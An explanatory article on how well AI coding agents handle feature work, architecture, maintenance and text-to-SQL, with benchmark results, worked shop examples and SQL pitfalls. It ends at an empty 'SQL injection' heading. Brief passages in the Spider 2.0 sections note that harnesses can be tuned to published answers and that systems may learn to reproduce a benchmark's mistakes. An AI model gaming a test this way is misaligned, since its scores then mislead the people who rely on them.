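Newer models score higher on more recent benchmarks of this kind of work, but they still fail often. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the benchmark's tasks, which include open-ended features, and Claude Fable 5 solved 46.5%. When solution quality also counted, Fable 5 led with 29.1%, and GPT-5.5 fell to 15.9%.

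Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a test on private code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result in September, 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so another ten could easily have given a score 20 points higher or lower. None of these benchmarks reuses FeatureBench's tasks, so they can't show how far the 11% score on FeatureBench has risen.

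### What the large builds had

The successful projects were far larger than the FeatureBench tasks, so size can't explain the difference in results. The table compares the three.

| | gotree | C compiler | FeatureBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 |
| Size | 16,000 lines (original) | 100,000 lines | 790 lines (average task) |
| Program to compare with | The original | GCC | None |
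| Outcome | 2,000 of 2,001 tests passed | Builds Linux; passes 99% of most test suites | 11% of tasks completed |

Newer models did the larger jobs, but Carlini had also given the compiler project to Opus 4.5, the model that completed 11% of the FeatureBench tasks. Opus 4.5 had a good set of checks for this project and wrote a working compiler that passed large test suites, although the compiler could not compile any large real program. The model had no such checks on FeatureBench, where it usually failed to finish a feature of a few hundred lines. The comparison is loose, since a compiler is a textbook subject and the FeatureBench features often are not, but it suggests that the checks made a large difference.

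A FeatureBench agent could run the program's other tests and write its own. But if it misunderstood what the feature should do, its own tests would contain the same misunderstanding. An agent rebuilding gotree could discover such a mistake by running the original program. The columns of the compounding table differ in m, the share of errors that go unnoticed, and the FeatureBench agents were working with a high m.

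The agents also did less work per line on FeatureBench, where Opus 4.5 generated about 34,000 tokens per task, or 43 for each line of an average solution, compared with 1,400 per line for the compiler. They may have stopped early because nothing showed them that the feature was incomplete. If so, a larger budget would not have helped much.

Carlini warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agent will solve the wrong problem. He spent more effort on the tests and the agents' environment than on anything else. Tests were easier to create for MirrorCode, because each original program could produce as many correct answers as the designers wanted.

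The online shop is in a similar position with its payment files. The accounts department has already processed thousands of them, so an agent can compare its results with the recorded payments. The shop should keep a third of the files back, as Epoch does with its tests, to check whether the new code also works on files the agent wasn't given. The loyalty scheme has no such records. Somebody could write two hundred examples of how points should behave for the agent to use, but they would have to make most of the scheme's hard decisions to write them.

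## Architecture and long-term maintenance

Two hundred examples would settle how the loyalty scheme behaves, but not where in the shop's software it belongs. The shop could add it to the ordering program or build a separate program with its own database, and both versions could pass every example. But the choice determines which part of the system holds the points, which other parts may change them, and how hard the scheme will be to alter later.

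### Whether to split the ordering system

A larger architectural choice is whether the shop should split its ordering system, which is currently one program with one database. When a customer pays, the program records the order and lowers the stock count in a transaction, a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. The shop could instead use two programs, an order service and a stock service, each with its own database, that exchange messages over a network.

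The split makes it harder to keep the data consistent. An ordinary transaction can't cover both databases, so an order may briefly exist while the stock count still includes the item, and a second customer can buy it. To prevent this, the order service has to reserve the item before taking payment and release it if the payment fails.

The network can also fail. If the order service sends a reservation request and gets no reply, either the request or the reply may have been lost. Retrying could reserve two items, unless each request carries a unique number that lets the stock service detect repeats. If the checkout needs both services, and each works 99.9% of the time and fails independently, it will be down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with less than nine for a single program with the same reliability.

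In return, two teams could each release their own service without waiting for the other, as long as neither changes the messages. A company with four developers would gain little from this, but one with forty might gain a lot.

Suppose the split would take 30 working days now or 120 in two years, when there will be more code to untangle, and running two services would take an extra day a month. Splitting now would take 54 days over the two years. Waiting would take 120 days, but only if the shop turns out to need the split, so splitting now saves time on average only if the chance of that is above 45%. The chance depends on whether the shop will hire a second team or open a second warehouse. No test of the program can measure that chance, and both designs can do everything the shop needs today. *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (2026) makes the general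 point that architecture generation "lacks a single executable oracle".

### Reasons nobody wrote down

The argument that architecture is hard to automate has three premises: the facts needed to make architectural decisions are mostly unwritten, the results of those decisions take months to appear, and training rewards models for what a program can check immediately.

The classic source for the claim about unwritten facts is Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur concluded that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem, and that producing the program comes second. According to a summary, *Naur's Actual Argument*, people with such a theory can explain how the program relates to the world, justify why each part is as it is, and change it sensibly when needs change. The shop's code shows that orders and stock share a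 database, but not why. Perhaps the first developer was in a hurry, or perhaps the shop once sold the same sofa to twelve people, in which case splitting the database is much riskier.

One objection is that developers also learn a program by reading it. Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, accepts Naur's view and describes how a programmer builds a theory by reading the code carefully. An agent can read a whole repository, its history and its documents much faster than a person. But it starts each session with no memory of the last, so many teams write context files, instructions that the agent loads every time.

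Context files describe a program's layout more accurately than its rules. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked context files from 3,346 open-source projects against the code. About 98% of the references to folders and files were correct. Of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, 33 (18%) were already false when they were written, usually because of older code. One file banned a library from business code that used it in 107 places.

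An agent that reads such a rule can't tell whether it is a mistake, a future goal or a rule with unstated exceptions. A stated reason would help, and Naur considered such justification essential. But Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of popular repositories in which 74% of the instructions for agents gave no reason.

Some teams record the reasons for their design decisions in architecture decision records, which *Can LLMs Generate Architectural Design Decisions?* (2024) describes as short documents that set out the problem, the decision and its expected consequences. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, tested whether models can detect code that violates these decisions. Using 980 records from 109 projects, they had four small open models classify the code as complying with each decision, violating it or insufficient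 to judge. On the 305 decisions that people checked, the best model was right 91% of the time.

That model was much weaker on decisions that could not be settled from the code, recognising only 69% of them. Of the 92 decisions with wrong answers, 39 concerned infrastructure and deployment, which often depend on facts outside the program. The largest of the four models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and each was given only a few code excerpts per decision. A current agent with access to the whole repository would probably do better, but it still could not find a fact that only the warehouse manager knows.

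There is less evidence on whether models can make good decisions themselves. Su and colleagues summarise an early study in which GPT-4 proposed reasonable decisions that were still below human quality. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026) reports that evaluations in this field are often small. *SAKE* (2026) is larger, with 2,154 multiple-choice questions about architecture, but it tests textbook knowledge rather than open-ended decisions about a real system. METR's finding that models are weaker at judgment-heavy work than at coding also suggests caution.

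Agents make architectural decisions whenever they write a new program. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) cites a demonstration that changing only the wording of a prompt can produce structurally different systems for the same task. For example, a developer who asks for a loyalty scheme "quickly" might get a different structure from one who asks for it "carefully". Neither structure necessarily reflects the shop's needs, and a reviewer who checks only the scheme's behaviour won't notice the choice.

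### Replaying months of changes

Researchers can give an agent a long series of changes to make and see in a few hours, instead of months, how a design holds up. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from real Python projects. Each task spans two versions of a project that are, on average, 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) apart. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second changes the code, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

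Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a working test. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, so these results from March 2026 probably understate what current models can do. The benchmark also measures how carefully agents change code more than how well they design architecture, because the agents start from a structure that people designed, and tests from the later version determine what to build.

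*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 36 problems with a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. The agent starts each problem with an empty folder and extends its own code at each checkpoint, without knowing what will come next. In one problem, it builds a tool that searches Python files, then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, and later Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built assumptions about Python into every function must rewrite much of the program.

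GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, but it solved only 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no model completed a whole problem without an error. To solve a checkpoint, a model must also pass all the tests from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of the checkpoints, and all the tests of behaviour stated or shown in the specification at 66.8%. Many of its failures were therefore on cases that the agent had to infer, so the 14.8% score only partly reflects the quality of its designs.

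Orlanski and colleagues also measured how tangled the code became. They gave each function a weight:

weight = C × √(lines of code)

C is the function's cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of different paths through it. Erosion is the share of total weight in functions with C above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with C = 20, and ten functions of 25 lines with C = 2. The large function weighs 200 and the small ones weigh 10 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 67%. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy.

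Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-built repositories. The table shows average erosion levels, including for runs whose instructions listed bad habits to avoid.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 48% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 33% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with quality instructions | 28% | 24% | 9.2% |
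| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 32% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with quality instructions | 21% | 21% | 9.2% |
| Human repositories | 34% | 19% | – |

With the extra instructions, both GPT models wrote code with less erosion than the human average. How tangled agents' code is therefore depends partly on what developers ask for. The comparison is rough because the human repositories include large, mature projects, while the agents' programs were new.

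GPT-5.5 solved fewer checkpoints with the cleaner code. This suggests that tangled code was not the main reason for its failures, at least within the three to eight checkpoints of each problem.

### Whether agents' code is harder to change

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of inherited code more directly in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later change twice, once in code containing the developers' earlier changes and once in code containing its own. They ran five coding systems with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

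Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work than when they built on the developers' code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when all the tests for the earlier changes also had to pass. Most of the gap came from errors in the agents' earlier code, which already failed earlier tests in 68% of cases before the next task began. When their code passed those tests, agents did about as well as with the developers' code, with a difference of 2.7 points in favour of their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1).

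The agents had no access to these tests, so they couldn't detect what they had broken. A team with a good test suite would catch many such errors before merging. The result is encouraging for routine maintenance but provides little evidence about architecture, because half the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of code, the typical change affected 17 lines, and three successive changes are too few to expose a bad division into services.

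An earlier experiment found that agents usually had less success working in agent-written code than in human code, even when the agent-written code worked. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the bodies of some functions from existing programs and had agents rewrite them. They kept the versions that passed the original tests, then gave an agent the same follow-on task in the human code and in the agent's code. The largest drop in success was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on tasks from SWE-bench Pro. On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 7.7 points and GPT-5 gained 0.8.

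Standard measures of complexity mostly did not explain the difference. The clearest predictors of failure were small changes in how functions checked their inputs and handled errors. Two versions can pass the same tests but handle an empty order differently, and the next feature may depend on how it is handled. The human version may also have been in the models' training data, which would make it easier for them to extend. These models were older than those Pan and colleagues used, so part of the disagreement may reflect improvements in the models.

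*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether using an AI assistant to write code affects how easily other developers can extend it. The experiment took place in late 2024 with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java program with or without an AI assistant, and others then extended the resulting code without AI. The second group took about as long with either kind of code, and the quality of their work did not differ significantly. The study largely predates coding agents, whose users may know much less about the code they hand on.

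### Projects that adopted agents

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) is a longer test on real projects. It compared 806 open-source repositories that adopted the Cursor editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar ones that did not. It measured how much more the adopters changed than the others over the same months, to remove trends that affected both groups.

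After adoption of an AI coding assistant, the number of lines added grew three- to fivefold in the first month, but that gain disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and total code complexity rose by 42%, and the higher complexity lasted.

Much of the increase came from the projects getting larger. In a second model that controlled for code size, adoption raised complexity by about 9% and had no significant effect on warnings. The researchers estimate that complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel the gain in speed, so the added complexity can't explain the whole slowdown. They suspect that many developers stopped using the tool. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) also associates agents that are more autonomous with higher complexity and more warnings.

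These measures describe code inside functions, but a project can have long, tangled functions and still be sensibly divided into parts. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) studied how 151 Java repositories were divided, about half of which had adopted agents. They counted architectural smells, which are faulty patterns in how parts depend on one another. The most common is a cycle, in which two parts need each other, so neither can change or run alone.

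In the six months after adoption, the number of smells stayed about the same (an increase of 1.1%, which could easily be due to chance), while the code grew by 12.8%. Agents had not visibly damaged these architectures, but six months may be too short for damage to appear. A program also can't detect every architectural mistake. For example, checking for cycles would not reveal that the shop never needed a stock service.

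### Rules a program can check

On the SWE-CI tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models wrote code that scored better than the human version on a checker of surface conventions, such as naming and line length, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity. These results only partly fit the idea that training teaches models whatever is easy to check, because a program can calculate the maintainability index just as quickly. The weakness may reflect which checks companies use in training, and they could change those. A better score would not guarantee a better design, though, because an agent can lower a function's complexity by splitting it into ten meaningless pieces.

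Teams don't have to wait for better training to add such checks. Suppose the shop keeps a single program but decides that ordering code must not touch the stock tables directly. A crude test can enforce the rule:

```python
for file in Path("shop/orders").rglob("*.py"):
    assert "shop.stock.database" not in file.read_text()
```

The test would miss the equivalent line `from shop.stock import database`, so real tools analyse the import statements instead of searching for text. If this check runs on every change, the agent gets an error message in seconds instead of leaving a problem for somebody to find a year later.

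*ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that derives checks like this from the instruction files teams already write for agents. In the code editor VS Code, for example, general helper functions belong in the lowest layer of the program, and the tool can detect when code in one layer depends on a layer it should not use. If a rule requires a judgment about what the code is for, the tool passes it to a language model, which can only warn of a possible violation.

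Teams can therefore already delegate the enforcement of stated rules, as long as people are responsible for the rules. *ArchGuard-APR* (2026) holds repair agents to a list of allowed dependencies. People write and review the list because an incomplete one can cause a sound repair to be rejected. Agents seem to break written rules rarely. Ghimire and Damian found new violations in 5 of 1,728 commits made with an agent's help and in 9 of 5,752 other commits. The rate was 1.8 times as high with agents, but with so few violations the difference could easily be due to chance.

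A team can also ask an agent to map dependencies. Before deciding on the split, the shop could have the agent list every place where ordering code reads or changes stock. A developer can compare the list with the import statements and the database's query log, which has a good chance of revealing any omissions.

Agents can also draft options. *MicroAgent* (2026) presents a system that proposes ways to divide an existing program into services, and describes two mistakes to look for: separating code that belongs together, and putting a widely shared function into a single service that every other service then has to call. *Towards a Characterization of Microservice Architectures Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) notes that good boundaries are hardest to find in old, poorly documented systems, which is also where teams most need help. The shop's draft would be more useful if the managers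 first told the agent about the sofa, the planned second warehouse and the number of developers they expect to hire.

Agents may also change the answer by reducing the work needed to restructure code. If they cut the work of splitting the system to a third, it would take 10 days now or 40 in two years. Running two services might still add 24 days of work, so splitting now would take 34 days in total and make sense only if the chance of needing the split were above 85%, instead of 45%. The reduced work is then a reason to keep the simple design and wait. It helps less with decisions that bind other companies. If suppliers have built their own programs around the stock service's messages, the shop can't drop the old format until they have all switched.

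## Writing a SQL query from a clear question

Text-to-SQL means turning a question in ordinary language into a SQL query. It should be easy to automate when the question has one right answer, because queries are short, models are trained on a lot of SQL, and running a query usually gives a result in seconds.

A question has one right answer only if everyone agrees on what its words mean. The earlier question about sales by country was unclear because it didn't specify how to treat tax and returns. "What is the combined total of the orders that include a garden product?" is clear if the shop's database has one column for order totals and another for item categories.

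### From question to query

An agent first finds the relevant tables and columns, a step called schema linking. It then chooses the joins, writes the query, runs it, and repairs it if the database reports an error or the result looks odd. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?* (Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas, 2026) shows a typical run for the question "How many superheroes have blue eyes?" The agent lists the tables and reads the schemas of two of them. One stores each superhero's eye colour as a number, and the other lists the colour each number stands for, so the query has to join them. The agent has a model check the draft for syntax errors, then runs it and gets the answer, 234.

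Schema linking is much harder when a database has hundreds of columns with similar names. In *CoeusBI*, Lian, Li and colleagues describe a system that thousands of people at the Chinese technology company Baidu use to ask questions about business data. They found that wide schemas and frequent joins both made the generated SQL less accurate. To reduce the need for joins, they have an agent prepare views in advance. A view is a saved query that other queries can treat as a table, so later queries don't need to repeat a join that the view already contains. A person can then check the join once instead of every time somebody asks a question.

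Database products also use different dialects of SQL. In an example from *Dial* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a text-to-SQL system ended a query for the ten best-paid employees with `LIMIT 10`, which works in MySQL but not in Oracle, so Oracle returned an error message. An agent can read such a message and write `FETCH FIRST 10 ROWS ONLY` instead. A misspelled column name also produces an error, so an agent can usually fix both kinds of mistake before a person sees the query.

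### A total that is 100 too high

A wrong join may produce no error at all. Suppose the shop has two orders. Order 1 has a total of 100 and contains a spade and a hose, and order 2 has a total of 50 and contains a rake. All three items are garden products, so the answer to the question about garden orders is 150. This query looks reasonable:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.total)
FROM orders
JOIN order_items ON order_items.order_id = orders.id
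WHERE order_items.category = 'garden';
```

The join produces one row for each item and repeats the order's total in each row:

| Order | Total | Item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Spade |
| 1 | 100 | Hose |
| 2 | 50 | Rake |

The query adds up the middle column and returns 250. The database has done exactly what the query asked, so it reports no error. A correct query uses the items only to select orders, and adds each total once:

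```sql
SELECT SUM(total)
FROM orders
WHERE id IN (SELECT order_id FROM order_items WHERE category = 'garden');
```

Using `SUM(DISTINCT orders.total)` in the first query fixes the result here, returning 150. But it ignores repeated values, so it would also count two different orders of 50 only once.

The mistake is easy to see with two orders, but with 100,000 orders, most of them containing a single garden product, the result might be only 8% too high, and a manager would have no reason to doubt it. Someone can catch the error by counting the joined rows and the distinct orders among them. If there are three rows but only two orders, the query is adding at least one order's total more than once. Comparing the result with the shop's total sales wouldn't help, because the inflated figure would still be lower.

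### Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0

Researchers measure text-to-SQL mainly by execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same result as a reference query. Much of the published evidence comes from three benchmarks. The table gives their sizes, which Zheng, Song and colleagues (2027) compiled in *TSSDA*. Spider 2.0-Snow is the version of Spider 2.0 that runs entirely on Snowflake, a cloud database.

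| | Spider | BIRD | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10,181 | 12,751 | 547 |
| Databases | 200 | 95 | 152 |
| Tables per database | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Columns per database | 27 | 55 | 812 |
| Words and symbols per reference query | 19 | 31 | 162 |

Spider, a benchmark for writing SQL queries from questions, appeared in 2018. Its databases have five tables on average, while those in an earlier benchmark, WikiSQL, had one each, so WikiSQL's questions never needed a join. The best systems now reach 91.2% on Spider, according to *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), which describes such benchmarks as saturated and contaminated.

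BIRD, from 2023, added large databases of messy real-world data and questions that require outside knowledge. A question about loans, for example, may come with the hint that only an account's owner can take out a loan. On the leaderboard in BIRD's paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, ChatGPT's scores in March 2023 were 39% with these hints and 27% without them. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96%.

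Scores on BIRD have roughly doubled since then. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, report a top leaderboard score of 82% in August 2026. Many of the leading systems add separate steps to a model for schema linking, repair and voting. BIRD also has a single-model track that restricts such additions, according to Google Cloud. An earlier Google system scored 76.13% on that track. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports 80.04% for its successor in June 2026, compared with 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

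Spider 2.0 tests models on company-sized databases, some with more than 3,000 columns, and on queries that can exceed 100 lines. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 17.1% of the tasks when the benchmark launched in 2024. GPT-4o solved 10.1%, compared with 86.6% on the original Spider. By the end of May 2026, the best system on Spider 2.0-Snow had reached 90.31%.

Better models explain only part of that rise. On the same leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 26% in XLANG Lab's own basic harness, 38% in one company's harness and 61% in another's. The harness makes a much larger difference here than Mehtiyev and Assunção found for bug fixes, where the choice of model mattered more. A good harness may especially help find the right few columns among 812. But XLANG Lab has published the expected answers to all the questions, so developers can adjust a harness until its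 answers match them, and some of the gain may not carry over to other databases.

### How a wrong query passes and a right one fails

Execution accuracy is the share of generated queries that return the same result as their reference queries when both run on the same test database. Comparing the text of the queries instead would be unfair because many different queries can express the same request.

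A wrong query passes if the test data doesn't reveal its error. If every order in the shop's test database contained one item, the faulty garden query would return the right total. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParSEval* that many errors appear only with particular data, such as duplicate rows or NULLs, which mark missing values. Their tool generates small databases designed to make two different queries return different results.

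*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) describes a faulty reference query in BIRD. The question is which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and the reference query sorts them character by character, so it would treat a lap of "11:00.365" as faster than one of "2:05.000". No lap in the original data revealed the mistake, so Jin and Zhu added one to keep queries with the same fault from passing.

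A correct query can fail if the reference query is wrong, or if the question allows several answers and the benchmark accepts only one. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) note in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that a request for "a list of customers" could reasonably return names, customer numbers or both. They add that evaluation programs differ in how they treat extra columns, row order and empty results, so the same query can pass in one program and fail in another.

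### Errors in the reference answers

Jin and Zhu checked how often the benchmarks are wrong. They had an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model test each question and reference query against the database and report anything suspicious. SQL experts reviewed every report and made the final decision. They also searched for more cases of the mistakes they had found and included errors from an earlier audit.

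They found errors in 263 of the 498 different questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a smaller official set, or 52.8%. In Spider 2.0-Snow, 76 of the 121 questions with public reference queries had errors, or 62.8%. Some had more than one kind:

| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't do what the question asks | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or schema | 152 | 44 |
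| The question or query relies on wrong subject knowledge | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |

Misreading the data was the most common problem in both benchmarks. In BIRD's database of Californian schools, one column distinguishes schools from school districts. BIRD labels that column as not useful, so several of its queries about schools include districts. In four of the Spider 2.0-Snow queries, a join or similar operation multiplied the rows and nothing removed the duplicates, much as in the garden query, even though people wrote these queries and reviewers checked them.

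To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that had errors. They then ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. These six changed places the most or had been near the top:

| System | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
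| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%. For 12 of the questions it newly got right, Jin and Zhu had changed only the reference query, and in 11 of those cases CHESS's original query was already correct. The other 14 gains came on questions whose wording or hints they had also corrected, so CHESS benefited from clearer instructions as well as fairer marking.

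The exact ranks are uncertain because each question in a sample of 100 changes a system's score by one percentage point. But the sample's original ranking agreed well with the ranking on the full development set (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order). The correlation between the original and corrected rankings was only 0.32, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 16 systems. A company that chose the top system on the uncorrected list would have had little reason to expect it to be the best.

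These errors also make high scores hard to interpret. If every error Jin and Zhu found in Spider 2.0-Snow changed the result, a system that always answered correctly would score about 37%, far below the leader's 90%. The gap has several possible explanations. Some errors don't affect the result on the test data, and Jin and Zhu audited a version from before XLANG Lab updated its reference queries in October 2025. Systems may also have learned to reproduce the benchmark's mistakes. In seven questions, for instance, an answer passes only if the query removes quotation marks, a step not mentioned in the question.

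The errors in BIRD probably make models look worse than they are. Zhu and colleagues tested models on a version of Mini-Dev with corrected reference queries, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s. About 16% of the questions in that version are still ambiguous, so a model that answered every clear question correctly but guessed the wrong meaning of every ambiguous one would score about 84%. Models surely guess some of the ambiguous questions right, so they must also fail on some clear ones, but their success rate on clear questions is likely to be above the mid-80s.

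Zhu and colleagues also used the corrected data to train a model. They audited about 2,500 questions from BIRD's training set and found that 52.1% had wrong reference queries, which would have rewarded the model for wrong answers. Their model, ReViSQL-K2.6, writes 16 queries for each question and picks one from the largest group that returns the same result. It scored above the human score of 92.96%, at $0.56 per question, but the human score comes from a different test, which used BIRD's original questions and reference queries.

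### Speed and cost over large data

Execution accuracy ignores how long a query takes and what it costs. Eizaguirre and colleagues measured both, using the same agent with ten models available in February 2026. They chose eight BIRD questions that nearly all the models answered well, so the test says little about accuracy in general. The table shows five of the models:

| Model | Right results | Average time | Cost per valid result |
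|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 6.6 seconds | 1.1 cents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 8.4 seconds | 0.4 cents |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 8.4 seconds | 1.2 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 12.6 seconds | 3.6 cents |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 79.6 seconds | 1.3 cents |

On small databases, the model took up most of the total time. Having the model check the query before running it took the longest, between 42% and 72% of the total. The difference between models matters to an analyst who asks one question after another, because waiting 80 seconds instead of seven interrupts the work. But GLM-5's long times were partly due to an unstable connection to the provider.

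Eizaguirre and colleagues also used TPC-H, a standard database speed test whose data can be scaled to any size. With a hundred times as much data, one of its more complex queries took 13.3 times as long to run on the same group of machines. At that size, running the query took longer than writing it.

Wrong queries are expensive when each run over the database costs a lot. If an attempt costs C and is right with probability p, and the user repeats it until it is right, a valid result costs C/p on average. Suppose the model costs one cent per attempt. On a small database where running the query is practically free, a valid result costs 1.11 cents at 90% accuracy and 1.25 cents at 80%. On a large database where each run costs $5, it costs $5.57 at 90% and $6.26 at 80%. The lower accuracy adds about 70 cents per question instead of a fraction of a cent, so a more accurate model can easily save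 money even if it costs more per attempt.

The formula assumes that the user recognises a wrong result and tries again. A user who believed the garden total of 250 would stop after one attempt, and the cost of the error would then depend on how the shop used the figure. The agent can save money on visible failures by trying the query on a day's data first. Eizaguirre and colleagues also stopped their agent after its first full run, because an agent that keeps revising and rerunning a query can run up a large bill. They accepted results with an extra column, since deleting the column is much cheaper than rerunning the query.

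### Which queries need only a light check

An imperfect check can still be useful. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) tests two checks that use a separate model session and need no reference query. In the first, a model translates the query back into ordinary language and compares the translation with the original question. The faulty garden query might become "add the order's total once for every garden item", which shows the mistake. In the second, a model invents a small database, works out the answer to the question directly and compares it with the query's result. With the spade, the hose and the rake, the model would get 150 and the query would return 250.

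Together, such checks flagged 64% of the errors made by a leading text-to-SQL system. If a model gets 85 of 100 queries right, the checks would catch about 10 of the 15 errors and miss the other five. The shop could accept those five errors when choosing products for its front page, but not when preparing its tax return.

The delegation formula shows how much time a short check can save. Suppose an analyst needs 20 minutes to write a query by hand, delegating it takes four minutes, the model is right 85% of the time and each unnoticed error wastes five hours. If half the errors go unnoticed, delegation takes an average of 4 + 0.15 × (10 + 150) = 28 minutes, longer than writing the query by hand. If two more minutes of checking reduce the unnoticed share to one in ten, the average falls to about 13 minutes. These numbers are illustrative, but two minutes is enough to count the rows before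 and after a join and work out one or two orders by hand.

A query is a good candidate to delegate with a light check if it reads from a few tables whose columns have obvious meanings, uses a common SQL dialect and contains at most one join that can repeat rows. It also helps if the company already has a figure that the result must match. For example, if an agent adds up sales by country, the analyst can check that the countries sum to the total in the accounts.

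A query with several such joins needs careful reading. If an order has two items and three payments, joining all three tables produces six rows, each containing the order's total. Queries in unfamiliar dialects also need more care. Zheng and colleagues tested models on databases for time series, such as sensor readings, which have their own commands for time windows and missing values. GPT-6.1 wrote queries that ran without an error 78% of the time, but only 49% of all its queries returned the right result, so more than a third of those that ran gave a wrong result without an error.

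A mistake in a query saved for a monthly report can do more harm than one in a one-off query, because it recurs every month and people trust the query more the longer it has been in use. Before saving a query, the analyst should test it on a small set of made-up orders, including one with several items, one with none and two with the same total.

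## Dynamic SQL, stored procedures and database upkeep

Many programs use dynamic SQL, which is SQL text they assemble while running. On the online shop's order search page, for example, staff can fill in any of ten filters and choose a column to sort by, so the query doesn't exist until somebody presses "search". A saved report, by contrast, runs the same query every month, so an analyst can test it once and rely on it.

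One fixed query could cover every case with conditions such as "the status matches, or the user left it empty", but a query with ten such conditions is hard to read and often slow. Course notes from the database company Postgres Pro list reports with many optional parameters as a case where building the query at run time is sometimes easier.

### A search page with optional filters

This simplified version has two filters:

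```python
SORT_COLUMNS = {"date": "order_date", "total": "total"}

def search_orders(db, status=None, min_total=None, sort="date"):
    conditions, values = [], []
    if status is not None:
        conditions.append("status = ?")
        values.append(status)
    if min_total is not None:
        conditions.append("total >= ?")
        values.append(min_total)
    sql = "SELECT id, order_date, total FROM orders"
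    if conditions:
        sql += " WHERE " + " AND ".join(conditions)
    sql += " ORDER BY " + SORT_COLUMNS[sort]
    return db.execute(sql, values)
```

Each filter is either on or off, so ten filters produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different queries. Sorting by any one of five columns, in either direction, raises the number to 10,240. Testing each filter alone takes ten tests and covers about 1% of the 1,024 filter combinations.

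Such tests miss faults that appear only when filters are combined. Suppose a developer adds a "needs attention" filter with the condition `status = 'unpaid' OR status = 'overdue'`, without brackets around it. The filter works alone. But SQL evaluates AND before OR, so when a user also asks for orders of at least 100 euros, the limit applies only to the overdue orders, and the page lists every unpaid order, including those under 100 euros.

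Six well-chosen tests can cover every on/off combination of every pair of filters. A computer can also check all 10,240 queries by comparing each result with that of a plain Python loop that filters the same few hundred made-up orders. An agent can write this check in minutes. The check won't catch a mistake made in both the loop and the query, such as misreading whether "until 31 March" includes orders placed on that day.

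### SQL injection

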